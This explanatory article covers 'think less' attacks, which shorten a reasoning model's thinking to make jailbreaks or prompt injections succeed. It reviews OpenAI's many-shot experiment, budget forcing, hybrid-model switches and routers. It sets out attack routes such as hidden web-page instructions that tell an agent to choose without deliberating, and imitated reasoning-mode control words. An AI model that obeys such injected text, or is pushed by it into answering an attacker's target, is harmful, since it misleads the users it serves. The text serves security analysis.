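# "Think less" attacks: weakening an AI model's safety by cutting its reasoning short

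## How reasoning models decide how long to think

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. That reasoning can run to many pages or be absent, and on most current systems its length varies from one request to the next. In a "think less" attack, which OpenAI researchers named in a 2025 study, an adversary exploits this variation by trying to make the model reason less than it otherwise would, so that it becomes easier to mislead or misuse. Whether that can work depends on what sets the length of the reasoning. Most of what sets it is ordinary engineering that developers built with cost and quality in mind.

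### From prompt to answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, then picks one and appends it. A reasoning model does this in two stages, which *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes as a reasoning stage and a response stage. In the reasoning stage, each new token depends on the prompt x and the reasoning already written. In the response stage, the answer a depends on the prompt and the whole of the reasoning r. The model first draws r from p(r | x) and then draws a from p(a | x, r).

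The tokens in r are the thinking tokens. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that a model typically stops thinking by generating an explicit end-of-thinking marker. No separate timer controls when this happens. The marker has some probability of being generated at each step, and anything in the preceding text that raises that probability makes the thinking shorter.

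Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer one request, and researchers usually measure it by counting thinking tokens. Users of commercial models rarely see those tokens. OpenAI tells developers who call its models how many there were but does not return the tokens themselves.

Why would the extra text help? Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, uses the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 as its example. A quick look suggests 3, since the digits of 1071 add up to 9 and those of 462 to 12, and so 3 divides both. A model that had to answer at that point might well settle for 3, which is wrong. A few more lines fix it:

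- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide the remainder, 147, so each line replaces the problem with a smaller one that has the same answer. The last nonzero remainder, 21, is the greatest common divisor. Each line is easy, and writing out the results helps because the next step can use them and a hasty guess may contradict them.

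### What sets the length

How long a reasoning model thinks depends first on its training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward depends only on correctness, long reasoning that reaches the right answer scores the same as short reasoning, and models tend to write far more than easy questions need. The usual remedy is to reward brevity as well, which Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) express as U = A + γL in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*. Here A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is a reward that grows as the output gets shorter, and γ sets the weight given to L.

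Their measurements show how such a reward separates easy problems from hard ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% when it always thought and 75.1% when it never did. On AIME 2025, a harder American competition paper, the scores were 59.3% and 20.2%. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct answer earns 1 and skipping the thinking adds 0.2. Skipping would then raise the average reward on MATH-500, where it loses about 0.16 in accuracy, but lower it on AIME, where it loses about 0.39.

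Rewarding short answers can cause a model to drift towards never thinking. The training method that Xu and colleagues started from compares each of several attempts at a problem with their average score. Once short correct attempts score higher, a long correct attempt can fall below that average, and training then makes similar attempts less likely. Xu and colleagues changed the method to give short correct attempts a bonus without discouraging long correct ones. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model answered without thinking on 77.6% of MATH-500 problems but on only 9.6% of AIME 2025 problems. Averaged over three benchmarks, it generated 43.9% fewer tokens than the version that always thought, and its accuracy was 3.6 points higher. Commercial developers seldom publish their reward functions, so these figures illustrate the technique and may not match any particular product.

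Training teaches reasoning models to estimate how difficult a request is. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, its Claude models adjust their thinking to the complexity of each request, so a simple factual question may get none, while a multistep maths problem or a tricky bug gets more. Google describes the same default for its Gemini models. In its examples, asking where DeepMind was founded needs no thinking, comparing electric with hybrid cars needs some, and a competition problem about number bases needs the maximum. The model can base its estimate only on the text it is given, including anything supplied by the user or a retrieved document. Anthropic tells developers that the wording of a prompt can make Claude think more or less often, and that the effect can be sensitive to the exact phrasing.

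The effort setting is a control for requesting more or less thinking, in addition to the model's own estimate. A developer usually chooses it in the software that calls the model. Anthropic describes its five levels roughly as follows.

| Effort setting | Thinking in Claude models |
|---|---|
| low | As little as possible; none on simple tasks |
| medium | Moderate; may skip simple queries |
| high | Almost always; deep on complex tasks |
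| xhigh | Always, with extended exploration |
| max | Always, with no constraint on depth |

Most Claude models run at high effort unless the developer changes the setting, though Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 start at medium. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget." At low effort, Claude still thinks about a sufficiently hard problem, but less than at higher levels. OpenAI's scale runs from none to max, and the company likewise says its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at any given level. Several of the newest models don't let developers turn reasoning off. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set effort to none, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject attempts to disable thinking.

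Ordinary users have such controls too. On August 6, 2026, ChatGPT gained a slider that lets Plus and Pro subscribers choose how much thought goes into each response. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it together with a Think button that lets free users ask for deeper reasoning on a harder question. The levels now run from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro, and a subscriber's plan determines which are available, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Choosing Pro also switches to a different model. Some products use a router, a component that picks the model or mode for each request. OpenAI runs its safety evaluations at the lowest deployed reasoning settings because those cover the vast majority of usage, according to *GPT-5.6* (2026), its safety report for the August models.

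The last control is the hard token limit, which caps everything the model generates for one request, including both its thinking and its answer. A low limit tends to leave the customer with no answer, rather than the quick one that a low effort setting produces. If the model reaches the limit while it is still thinking, generation stops, and the customer can end up paying for reasoning without getting a visible answer. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting.

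### Budget forcing

To study how thinking affects a model, researchers need to control how long it thinks more precisely than effort settings or prompted requests allow. The standard tool is budget forcing, which *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced in January 2025. It works directly on the stream of tokens and can either shorten or lengthen the thinking.

To cap the thinking, the experimenter counts tokens and inserts the end-of-thinking marker when the count reaches the budget. The model then answers using whatever reasoning it has produced so far. To extend the thinking, the experimenter suppresses the marker when the model produces it and appends the word "Wait" to the reasoning. The model then continues as if it had generated that word itself. In one of the paper's examples, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and starts to end its reasoning. After the experimenter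 appends "Wait", the model rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

Forcing extra thinking raised the score of Muennighoff and colleagues' model on a 2024 competition exam from 50% to 57%. The gains leveled off after the end-of-thinking marker had been suppressed about six times, and suppressing it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) later combined the two directions to reach an exact count, appending "Wait" until the total hit the target and then letting the marker through. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* replaced "Wait" with a trained token, which produced larger gains where "Wait" had already helped but no statistically significant benefit where it had not.

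Budget forcing appeals to safety researchers because it lets them vary the length of reasoning while keeping the model and the attack the same. Wu and colleagues, for example, ran the same attacks on the same open models with budgets from 100 to 16,000 thinking tokens. Such results have two limits. Budget forcing requires control over how the model generates text, which someone running an open model has but a chatbot user does not. Also, reasoning cut off at token 100 may stop in mid-argument, which is not quite the same as short reasoning that the model ended on its own because it treated the question as easy.

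### Why providers want short thinking on easy requests

The most obvious reason to limit how long a model thinks is cost. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge developers for thinking tokens, including those hidden from everyone outside the company. OpenAI says a problem may take anywhere from a few hundred of these tokens to tens of thousands. On a free or flat-rate chat service, the provider pays for them, and OpenAI says a billion people use ChatGPT each week.

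Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, measured how much of this spending is wasted. They ran eight recent models at different effort settings and compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every setting, where more thinking could not have improved the result. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On a set of software repair tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. They concluded that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget that a model fits to the difficulty of the task. This is in slight tension with providers' descriptions of adaptive thinking, but the two are compatible. A model can spend less on easy tasks than on hard ones at every setting and still spend several times too much on the easy ones at a higher setting.

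More thinking also does not reliably improve the answer on a given task. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra-high effort on a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. Each task ran only once per setting, so chance may account for much of the difference. They advise starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after a check shows that the answer has failed. Turning reasoning off entirely can raise the cost of running some agents, models that work through a task in many steps with software tools. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much.

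The other reason is delay, since the visible answer normally starts after the thinking ends. Google warns that at its high thinking level, the first visible token may take significantly longer to appear. Someone who asks for a capital city does not want a long wait, so a provider has good reason to let the model cut its thinking short whenever a request looks easy.

### Four terms from security testing

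A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its rules forbid. For example, a school might set up an AI maths tutor to give hints but never final answers. A pupil jailbreaks it by inventing a story about a teacher who has lost the answer key, and the tutor gives the pupil the answers.

In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to redirect a model by putting instructions in material it reads, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a soup recipe. The page's footer contains an instruction for any AI reading it to recommend a certain brand of stock cube, and the assistant includes the recommendation in its summary. The user is the victim, and the attacker is a third party.

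The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. If pupils try 200 such stories on the tutor and 30 work, the rate is 15%. Many papers instead report the share of attempts that fail, so higher is better. Wu and colleagues call this "robustness", which would be 85% for the tutor, and OpenAI calls it the "defender success rate". These figures are comparable only when the attacks and the number of tries allowed are the same.

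The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. If the tutor receives 100 harmless questions and refuses four, including one about how to kill a frozen computer program, its over-refusal rate is 4%. This rate needs to be read together with the attack success rate, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Commercial systems also face this tradeoff to some extent. OpenAI acknowledges that the protections around GPT-5.6 can occasionally affect legitimate requests.

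## What a "think less" attack is, and the experiment that named it

The term "think less" attack comes from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), in which OpenAI's Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that a reasoning model resisted attacks better on many of their tests when it had more time to think. But this defence works only while the provider controls the thinking time, and a reasoning model largely determines how long it thinks. So they also tried a prompt meant to make the model think less. It raised the attacker's success rate, strongly on one of their two models and less on the other.

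### The definition and its premises

A "think less" attack aims to make a model easier to mislead or misuse by reducing its thinking. The baseline is how much the same model, at the same effort setting, would have thought about the request without interference. If a model uses only 50 thinking tokens because a question is easy, its thinking has not been reduced. An attempt counts as an attack even if it fails.

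Zaremba and colleagues define the attack similarly, but mention only a greater susceptibility to errors. Surveys soon adopted the term. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, class it as a "reasoning length attack", alongside attacks that make a model think too much. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) discusses it under "underthinking", meaning abnormally short or absent reasoning on a task that needs it. Underthinking can happen without an attacker, so the two terms aren't interchangeable. Despite its name, *ThinkLess* (2025) is a harmless method for making reasoning more efficient.

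The case for worrying about these attacks is a short argument:

1. An attacker can lower the amount of thinking a model does on a request.
2. When a model thinks less, attacks on it succeed more often.
3. So an attacker can succeed more often by lowering the amount of thinking.

The conclusion follows only if both premises hold for the same model, the same kind of request and the same range of thinking. Suppose a model resists an attack equally well with 5,000 or 2,000 thinking tokens and gives way only below 300. An attacker who can cut its thinking from 5,000 to 2,000 tokens has satisfied the first premise but gained nothing. The method of shortening also mustn't hurt the attack more than the shorter thinking helps it, for instance by making the model more likely to detect the attack.

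For the second premise to hold, the shorter thinking must also cause the extra successes, not merely accompany them. Even the direction of the effect is open to dispute. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that removing the thinking from open reasoning models made them better at resisting harmful queries and jailbreaks, but also less helpful.

### Four borderline cases

Skipping the thinking is often a sensible choice, as when someone picks ChatGPT's Instant mode to convert a recipe to metric units. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared models' answers with and without long thinking when a model gets several tries at a problem and one correct answer is enough. As the number of tries grew, the model did about as well or better without long thinking, and it used far fewer tokens. But if someone picks Instant because they expect it to refuse less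 often, the choice becomes part of an attack, even though the provider receives the same setting as it would for the recipe.

A request for a brief answer is also innocent. It concerns the length of the answer, and a model can reason for pages before replying "21". The request may shorten the reasoning as a side effect, but nobody is trying to weaken the model. Even an explicit instruction to skip the reasoning may fail. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of efficiency methods, notes that models frequently reason despite such prompts.

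Suppose an agent is buying train tickets, and a web page contains a hidden instruction to choose without deliberating. This is a prompt injection. It is also a "think less" attack if the page's author hopes that a hurried agent will overlook something, such as an expensive insurance policy already in the basket. The page doesn't need a second instruction telling the agent to buy the insurance. The same instruction would not be a "think less" attack if the site's operator only wanted agents to leave sooner, although a provider would probably want to block it too.

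The hardest case is an attack that shortens thinking by accident. An attacker writes a jailbreak without considering the length of the reasoning, and the model happens to reason half as long as usual. The definition excludes this case because the attacker never tried to reduce the thinking, which may seem awkward since the harm is the same. In the reverse case, an attacker deliberately shortens the thinking, but the attack succeeds because its wording is persuasive and would have worked at any length. Intent is therefore separate from how an attack works, and the OpenAI experiment provides much better evidence about the first than the second.

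### Many-shot jailbreaking

The experiment built on an existing attack called many-shot jailbreaking, which exploits language models' tendency to pick up patterns from their prompts. If a prompt lists twenty English words with their French translations, then a twenty-first English word on its own, the model will usually translate it without being told to. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of the undesired behaviour, each called a "shot", and then adds the real request.

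*Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) used hundreds of such examples, which had become possible only because models could accept much longer prompts. The attack's effectiveness followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of examples changed it by roughly the same factor.

Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author, writes that learning from harmless examples often follows the same law. That may help explain why the attack is hard to train away without damaging a useful ability. Fine-tuning (further training) against it only increased the number of examples an attacker needed. Modifying the prompt worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

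### The experiment

Zaremba and colleagues attacked o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, both from OpenAI's first series of reasoning models. In each prompt, they told the model to ignore everything inside a marked span and solve a maths problem outside it. The attacker could write anything inside the span except its closing tag. This setup is a simplified version of an agent that has to read untrusted text without obeying it.

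The problems were additions and multiplications of two-digit numbers, plus competition questions from the MATH dataset. (Some of the paper's captions mention four-digit arithmetic, but its task description and examples use two-digit numbers.) The attacker had one of three goals: to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by seven. The target answers for the paper's sample problems are as follows.

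| Problem | Correct answer | Always 42 | Plus one | Times seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 + 98 | 172 | 42 | 173 | 1,204 |
| 72 × 77 | 5,544 | 42 | 5,545 | 38,808 |
| √(30 · 21 · 70) | 210 | 42 | 211 | 1,470 |

Artificial tasks like these leave no doubt about whether an attack succeeded, whereas even human graders often disagree about whether an answer to a harmful request breaks the rules. But getting a sum wrong is very different from giving a dangerous answer. The definition covers attempts to mislead a model and attempts to misuse it, but the paper's overview of its experiments lists the "think less" attack only for the maths tasks. The attack was therefore tested only as a way to mislead a model.

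In one transcript, the marked span contained 22 examples that all gave 42 as the answer. In its reasoning, the model noticed the pattern and considered following it. It then worked out that the examples were inside the span it had to ignore, multiplied 66 by 53 and answered 3,498. If it had stopped reasoning after noticing the pattern, it might well have answered 42.

For the "think less" test, Zaremba and colleagues compared two many-shot attacks, each with 64 examples. In the standard attack, the examples showed a model complying with the attacker's goal. The other attack used a prompt discovered by human red-teamers, people who look for ways to break a model. The researchers ran both attacks at various levels of requested compute and measured how often the answer matched the attacker's goal. They chose 64 examples because that was enough to compromise the models when compute was low. Since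 the standard attack already worked at the lowest levels, there was probably less room for a difference there.

### What it found

The "think less" version consistently succeeded more often than the standard version. The researchers marked each chart to show whether the gap exceeded 25 percentage points at one or more levels of compute. The mark therefore reflects the largest gap on a chart, which may be much bigger than the typical one. They describe the attack as strongly effective on o1-mini and less successful on o1-preview, but their discussion doesn't list which combinations of task and goal exceeded the 25-point threshold.

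They also measured how far the attack shortened the thinking by dividing the compute used without the "think less" attack by the compute used with it. A ratio of 2 would mean that the attack had halved the thinking. The reduction was significantly larger for o1-mini than for o1-preview, and Zaremba and colleagues give this as the reason the smaller model was more vulnerable. It is unclear whether "without" refers to the standard many-shot attack or to no attack at all, which matters somewhat because 64 examples could change the length of the reasoning by themselves.

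The explanation is plausible and fits both premises, but it rests on two models that differ in more ways than how easily an attacker can shorten their reasoning. For example, o1-preview may have been better at remembering which text to ignore. Comparisons between models can mislead here. *D-REX* (2025), a benchmark for deceptive reasoning, found that models with longer reasoning tended to be easier to jailbreak, but after sorting attempts by length within each model, it concluded that the link was probably not causal.

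The result also doesn't show that o1-preview was safe, since Zaremba and colleagues say that other prompts might have fooled it. They don't say which model the red-teamers were attacking when they discovered the prompt, and a prompt refined against one model could easily work less well on another.

### Were the other attacks "think less" attacks in disguise?

The new attack raised a doubt about the main result of Zaremba and colleagues' paper, that several other attacks became less successful as models thought longer. If those attacks worked by shortening the thinking, the result would be true but of little practical use, because they would cancel any extra thinking a provider requested.

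To check, they compared how much compute the models used with and without each attack. In most cases the distribution did not change significantly. In some it shifted towards longer thinking, for example with certain "soft tokens", which are strings of numbers that researchers optimise and feed directly into a model in place of ordinary text.

Another soft-token transcript shows an attack succeeding despite plenty of reasoning. The problem asked for the smallest positive integer b for which x² + bx + 2008 factors into two brackets with integer coefficients. The model listed the factor pairs of 2008 and found the correct answer, 259. Its reasoning then included a reminder to ignore the marked span and repeated the answer 259, but its final answer was 42.

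This is reasonable evidence that most of the other attacks didn't depend on cutting the thinking short. It also makes those attacks a better test of the second premise, because changes in the amount of thinking came mostly from the researchers, not the attacker. But "most cases" leaves some exceptions, which the researchers don't identify. Comparing whole distributions can also miss a small group of cases. If an attack succeeded on 4% of attempts, and the model barely thought during those successes, the overall distribution would hardly change. Comparing the success rate on unusually short runs with the rate on typical ones would be a sharper check. Zaremba and colleagues made that comparison for unusually long runs but not for short ones.

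### Wording and compute

A more serious weakness of the experiment is that the two prompts differed in wording as well as in how much thinking they left the model. The red-teamers' prompt might have succeeded because it shortened the reasoning, because it was more convincing, or both. Red-teamers keep prompts that work, whatever the reason, so their prompt is more likely to be persuasive.

The charts can't show which of these explanations is right, because their horizontal axis shows the compute that the researchers *requested*. At any point on that axis, the two attacks had the same setting, but the model may have done different amounts of thinking. The charts fairly show what a provider would experience after choosing a setting, but not whether the two prompts would work equally well against a model that thought for equally long.

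Wu and colleagues also complain that OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives little detail about how the company increased the compute. A web summary that accompanied the paper acknowledges that OpenAI's control over the compute was "not perfect" and that attackers could sometimes fool the model into not thinking.

Newer models still use a different amount of compute from what is requested. The developer Armin Ronacher points out that in OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, the effort setting is just a line of text in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In Raindrop's *think harder*, an informal test of GPT-5.6 Sol, asking the model to think hard at low effort raised its usage from 212 to 320 tokens, more than the 283 it used at maximum effort without the request.

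The missing control is to run both prompts again with the thinking fixed at the same length. Suppose, using invented figures, the standard attack succeeds 20% of the time when the model thinks for 2,000 tokens, and the "think less" attack succeeds 50% of the time after cutting the thinking to 500. The standard attack at 500 tokens and the "think less" attack at 2,000 tokens are then untested.

| | 2,000 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
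|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 20% | ? |
| "Think less" wording | ? | 50% |

Write S(w, t) for the success rate of wording w when the model thinks for t tokens. The gap of 30 points splits into two parts:

S(think less, 500) − S(standard, 2,000) = [S(standard, 500) − S(standard, 2,000)] + [S(think less, 500) − S(standard, 500)]

The first bracket is the effect of shortening the reasoning with the wording fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the wording with the length fixed. If the standard attack succeeds 45% of the time at 500 tokens, shortening accounts for 25 of the 30 points and wording for 5. If it succeeds 22% of the time, shortening accounts for 2 points and wording for 28. Zaremba and colleagues measured the total gap but did not measure the two effects separately.

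Filling the other empty cell would also show whether the "think less" wording can persuade a model even when it reasons at length. An experimenter should force the reasoning length in all four cells, including the two that already have figures, to avoid comparing forced reasoning with unforced.

Holding the length of the thinking fixed would also address the possibility that the attack's success shortens the thinking, rather than the other way around. A model that accepts 42 as the answer doesn't need to do the multiplication, so it may stop early because the attack has already worked. This could explain why thinking fell more in the more vulnerable model, even if shortening had no effect of its own.

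The three goals offer a partial test of why the "think less" attack works. Answering 42 takes no calculation, but a model has to solve the problem before it can add one to the answer or multiply it by seven. Zaremba and colleagues noticed that the standard attack with the times-seven goal failed when the model had very little compute, apparently because it couldn't complete the attacker's calculation. If the "think less" attack works by shortening the model's reasoning, its advantage should shrink or reverse for the times-seven goal at the lowest levels of compute. An advantage that stayed the same across all three goals would suggest that the wording mattered more. The researchers don't analyse their results this way.

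A provider should care which explanation is right, even though an attacker may not. If the lost thinking causes the damage, restoring that thinking should repair most of the damage. But if the prompt's wording is the cause, the same prompt may still work on a model that thinks for longer.

### Later evidence

OpenAI has replaced the models used in the experiment, o1-preview and o1-mini, several times. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the "think less" prompt on a current model, or the missing control on any model. Zaremba and colleagues describe the prompt but don't print it, which makes an exact replication difficult for outsiders.

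Wu and colleagues ran part of the control. Their budget-forcing runs correspond to one row of the table, but they did not compare a prompt designed to shorten thinking with one that wasn't.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) used a design closer to the missing comparison. They took 698 questions from two sets of difficult exam-style problems and compared paired runs of the same question at matched reasoning lengths. They tested a prompt that announces a token limit and, separately, the trained effort settings of the gpt-oss models. As they point out, shorter reasoning may mean only that the model stopped sooner. They measured accuracy on ordinary questions, but the same pairing would also work for studying an attack.

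The closest test on newer commercial models comes from *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), which added false but authoritative-sounding information to medical questions and varied the reasoning effort. For its more focused kind of misleading context, the attack success rates changed as follows.

| Model | Change in reasoning effort | Attack success rate |
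|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None to medium | 39.6% to 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Lower to higher | 42.6% to 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low to high | 61.7% to 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Raised to medium | 37.5% to 54.0% |

A "think less" attack would reverse these changes. An attacker would gain 3.5 percentage points by taking GPT-5.4 from medium reasoning to none, but lose 16.5 by undoing the increase on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. That makes the attack look unpromising, at least on this task. The researchers chose the effort settings themselves, so the figures bear only on the second premise and leave open whether an attacker could have forced the change.

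## How an outsider can reduce a model's thinking

In the medical test, the researchers chose the reasoning effort themselves. An attacker has to reduce it from outside, and how hard that is depends mainly on which part of the system they can reach.

| Route | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Text in the user's message | An account |
| Text in third-party content | Somewhere to put words that the model will read, such as a web page |
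| A mode switch written in the prompt | A model with such a switch, and software that lets it through |
| Tampering during training | Access to the training data or the model's weights |
| The router | A product that picks the model automatically, and a way to influence its choice |

An attacker can often reduce a model's thinking with the product's ordinary controls. A ChatGPT user can pick Instant, for example. By December 2025 there was also an "Answer now" button that cut off the model's thinking and produced an immediate reply, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Clever wording therefore matters mostly when the attacker can't use such controls. A developer may have fixed the effort setting, or the attacker may have only written a web page that the user's assistant reads.

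### Why text can shorten thinking

Any text that makes the end-of-thinking marker more likely can shorten a model's thinking, and training gives some kinds of text a large effect. Developers train models to follow instructions about style and length, and a model that has learned to keep its answers short on request may well shorten its reasoning too. Text that makes a hard question look easy can also shorten the reasoning, even if it doesn't mention thinking.

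Some models' reasoning is controlled by text in the prompt. The gpt-oss models have a line in the system prompt that sets reasoning effort, and several others switch reasoning on or off in response to a control word. The control and the request then reach the model in the same stream of tokens, so an unauthorized person can try to imitate the control. Whether the imitation works depends on the model's training and on any filtering the operator has added.

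None of this makes the effect dependable, and a prompt that shortens one model's thinking may do nothing to another's.

### Text from users and from third parties

There is little published evidence that users can reduce a model's thinking through their messages. The main demonstration is still the prompt that shortened o1-mini's reasoning, which was less effective on o1-preview. Anthropic's more recent advice says that phrasing can make Claude think less often. The company can count the tokens, but its advice concerns ordinary use and includes no figures. A user with an OpenAI developer account can check the token count to see whether an attempt has worked.

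It is difficult to measure from outside how much a prompt reduces a model's thinking, because the developer can change the model's thinking time between tests. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally lowered a third setting, Extended, which people choose when they want more thinking. OpenAI restored it on February 4, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Anyone who tested a "think less" prompt on Extended during those 25 days and compared the results with measurements from December might have attributed OpenAI's accidental reduction to the prompt.

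The o1-mini result is better evidence about third-party content than it first appears, because the researchers had told the model to ignore the span containing the attacker's text. That made the text more like content from a web page than a message from a user. So text with no authority over a model can still shorten its thinking, or at least it could in early 2025.

A web page's author has a harder job than the attacker in that experiment, though. The author doesn't know what the user asked for or which effort setting the developer chose, and normally gets no token count back. An agent may also read the page several steps before it makes the important decision, and may have started a new round of thinking by then. An attacker who controls a service between the user and the model has a much easier job, because they can add text to every request or lower the effort setting directly.

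### Hybrid models and their leaks

A hybrid model can either reason before it answers or answer directly. Developers usually build one by adding control words to the training prompts and fine-tuning the model on examples of both behaviours. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the resulting switch works. The paper compared Qwen3-8B, an open hybrid model from Alibaba, with thinking on and off, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size with no thinking mode. The questions came from two sets of competition maths problems and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The table gives accuracy and average output length.

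| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.8%, 4,384 tokens | 82.9%, 958 tokens | 59.9%, 703 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3%, 11,395 tokens | 24.0%, 4,062 tokens | 6.7%, 1,729 tokens |
| GPQA | 59.1%, 7,451 tokens | 47.9%, 1,365 tokens | 30.2%, 775 tokens |

The switch cut the output by 64% on AIME and by about 80% on the other two sets, and accuracy fell as well. With thinking off, the model left its reasoning section empty but still did some reasoning in the visible answer, including stopping to correct itself. Wang and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "hmm", which tend to mark second thoughts. Across all the MATH-500 answers they found 83,703 with thinking on, 646 with thinking off and none from the older model.

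How much reasoning leaks through when thinking is switched off depends on the measure. On MATH-500, the switch cut the number of hesitation words by more than 99% but left about a fifth of the text. Wang and colleagues also had another language model judge the outputs, and it found reasoning in 92–100% of the answers that three Qwen3 models gave with thinking off. This is weaker evidence of a leak than the percentages suggest, because the paper's sample prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, and a model without a thinking mode would also show its working.

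The comparison with Qwen2.5 can't isolate the effect of hybrid training, because the two generations of model also differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues therefore trained three versions of one base model, using only thinking examples, only direct answers, or a mixture. On MATH-500, the version trained only on direct answers averaged 430 tokens and used no hesitation words. The hybrid version kept reasoning at length with thinking off, averaging 2,971 tokens and using 64,622 hesitation words in total. Surprisingly, the same hybrid averaged only 854 tokens on AIME and produced a single hesitation word, so how much reasoning leaks through varies greatly with the questions.

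A count of thinking tokens can exaggerate the damage from a "think less" attack, because a model can still work through the problem in its answer when the log shows zero tokens in the reasoning section. Thinking and answering are also becoming harder to separate in commercial products. Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to start answering while it continues to think.

Better training can remove much of the reasoning that still appears when thinking is turned off. Wang and colleagues got shorter direct answers by using more training data, raising the share of direct answers in it, drawing the direct and reasoned examples from different questions, and teaching the model to reason before teaching it to switch modes. Together, these changes reduced the average MATH-500 answer with thinking off from 1,085 tokens to 585, and the number of hesitation words from 5,917 to 522, while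 accuracy held up in both modes. Providers would want this because customers who turn thinking off shouldn't have to pay for it. But it also means that anyone who can turn thinking off can remove more of the model's reasoning.

In these tests the researchers set the reasoning mode, as an operator would. A control word in a user's message or a retrieved document might have the same effect, depending on the model and the software around it. An operator can remove such words from untrusted text or choose a model whose reasoning mode is set outside the prompt.

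### Tampering during training

An attacker who can alter a model has more options than one who can only send it prompts. Research on an "unthinking" vulnerability has shown that attackers with enough access to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can make them skip their reasoning. An ordinary chatbot user doesn't have that access. The likely victim is a person or company that downloads a modified model, or fine-tunes a clean one on data from an unchecked source.

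Crude tampering with training data may not shorten a model's reasoning much. When Wang and colleagues raised the proportion of direct answers in their training data, the length of the model's reasoning with thinking turned on barely changed. A saboteur would probably need to teach the model something more specific than a general tendency to give short answers.

### How a router chooses

A router chooses which model will answer before any model starts thinking. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT combined a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for difficult ones, and a router that chose between them. The router weighed the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and the user's explicit intent, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025). A user who asked for careful thought was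 therefore supposed to get it.

The inner workings of OpenAI's router aren't public, but those of several open routers are. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, studied four from a framework called RouteLLM. Each chooses between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. For each request q it estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer, then compares this with a threshold α that the operator sets:

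- if P(strong wins | q) ≥ α, send q to the strong model
- otherwise, send q to the weak model

Raising α saves money by sending more requests to the weak model. The four routers differ in how they estimate the probability P. The first is a small text classifier, and the second computes a score for each pairing of model and request. The third looks up how the models did on similar past requests. The fourth uses a language model to predict a quality score from 1 to 5 for the weak model's answer, and sets P to the probability of a score below 4. Suppose it predicts a 4 with probability 0.5 and a 5 with probability 0.3. Then P is 0.2. In one of the tests, on school maths problems, α was about 0.34. Since P is below that, this request would go to the weak model.

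Nothing in the calculation concerns safety. A short harmful request can look just as cheap to answer as a short harmless one.

Sending a request to a weaker model is different from making the same model think less. The weaker model may have had different safety training, and it might comply with a harmful request however long it was allowed to think. Strictly, switching models is not a "think less" attack, because the term covers only cases where the same model becomes less safe when it thinks less. In the original GPT-5 system, a request that wasn't sent to the reasoning model got both a different model and less thinking.

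### The GPT-5 claim

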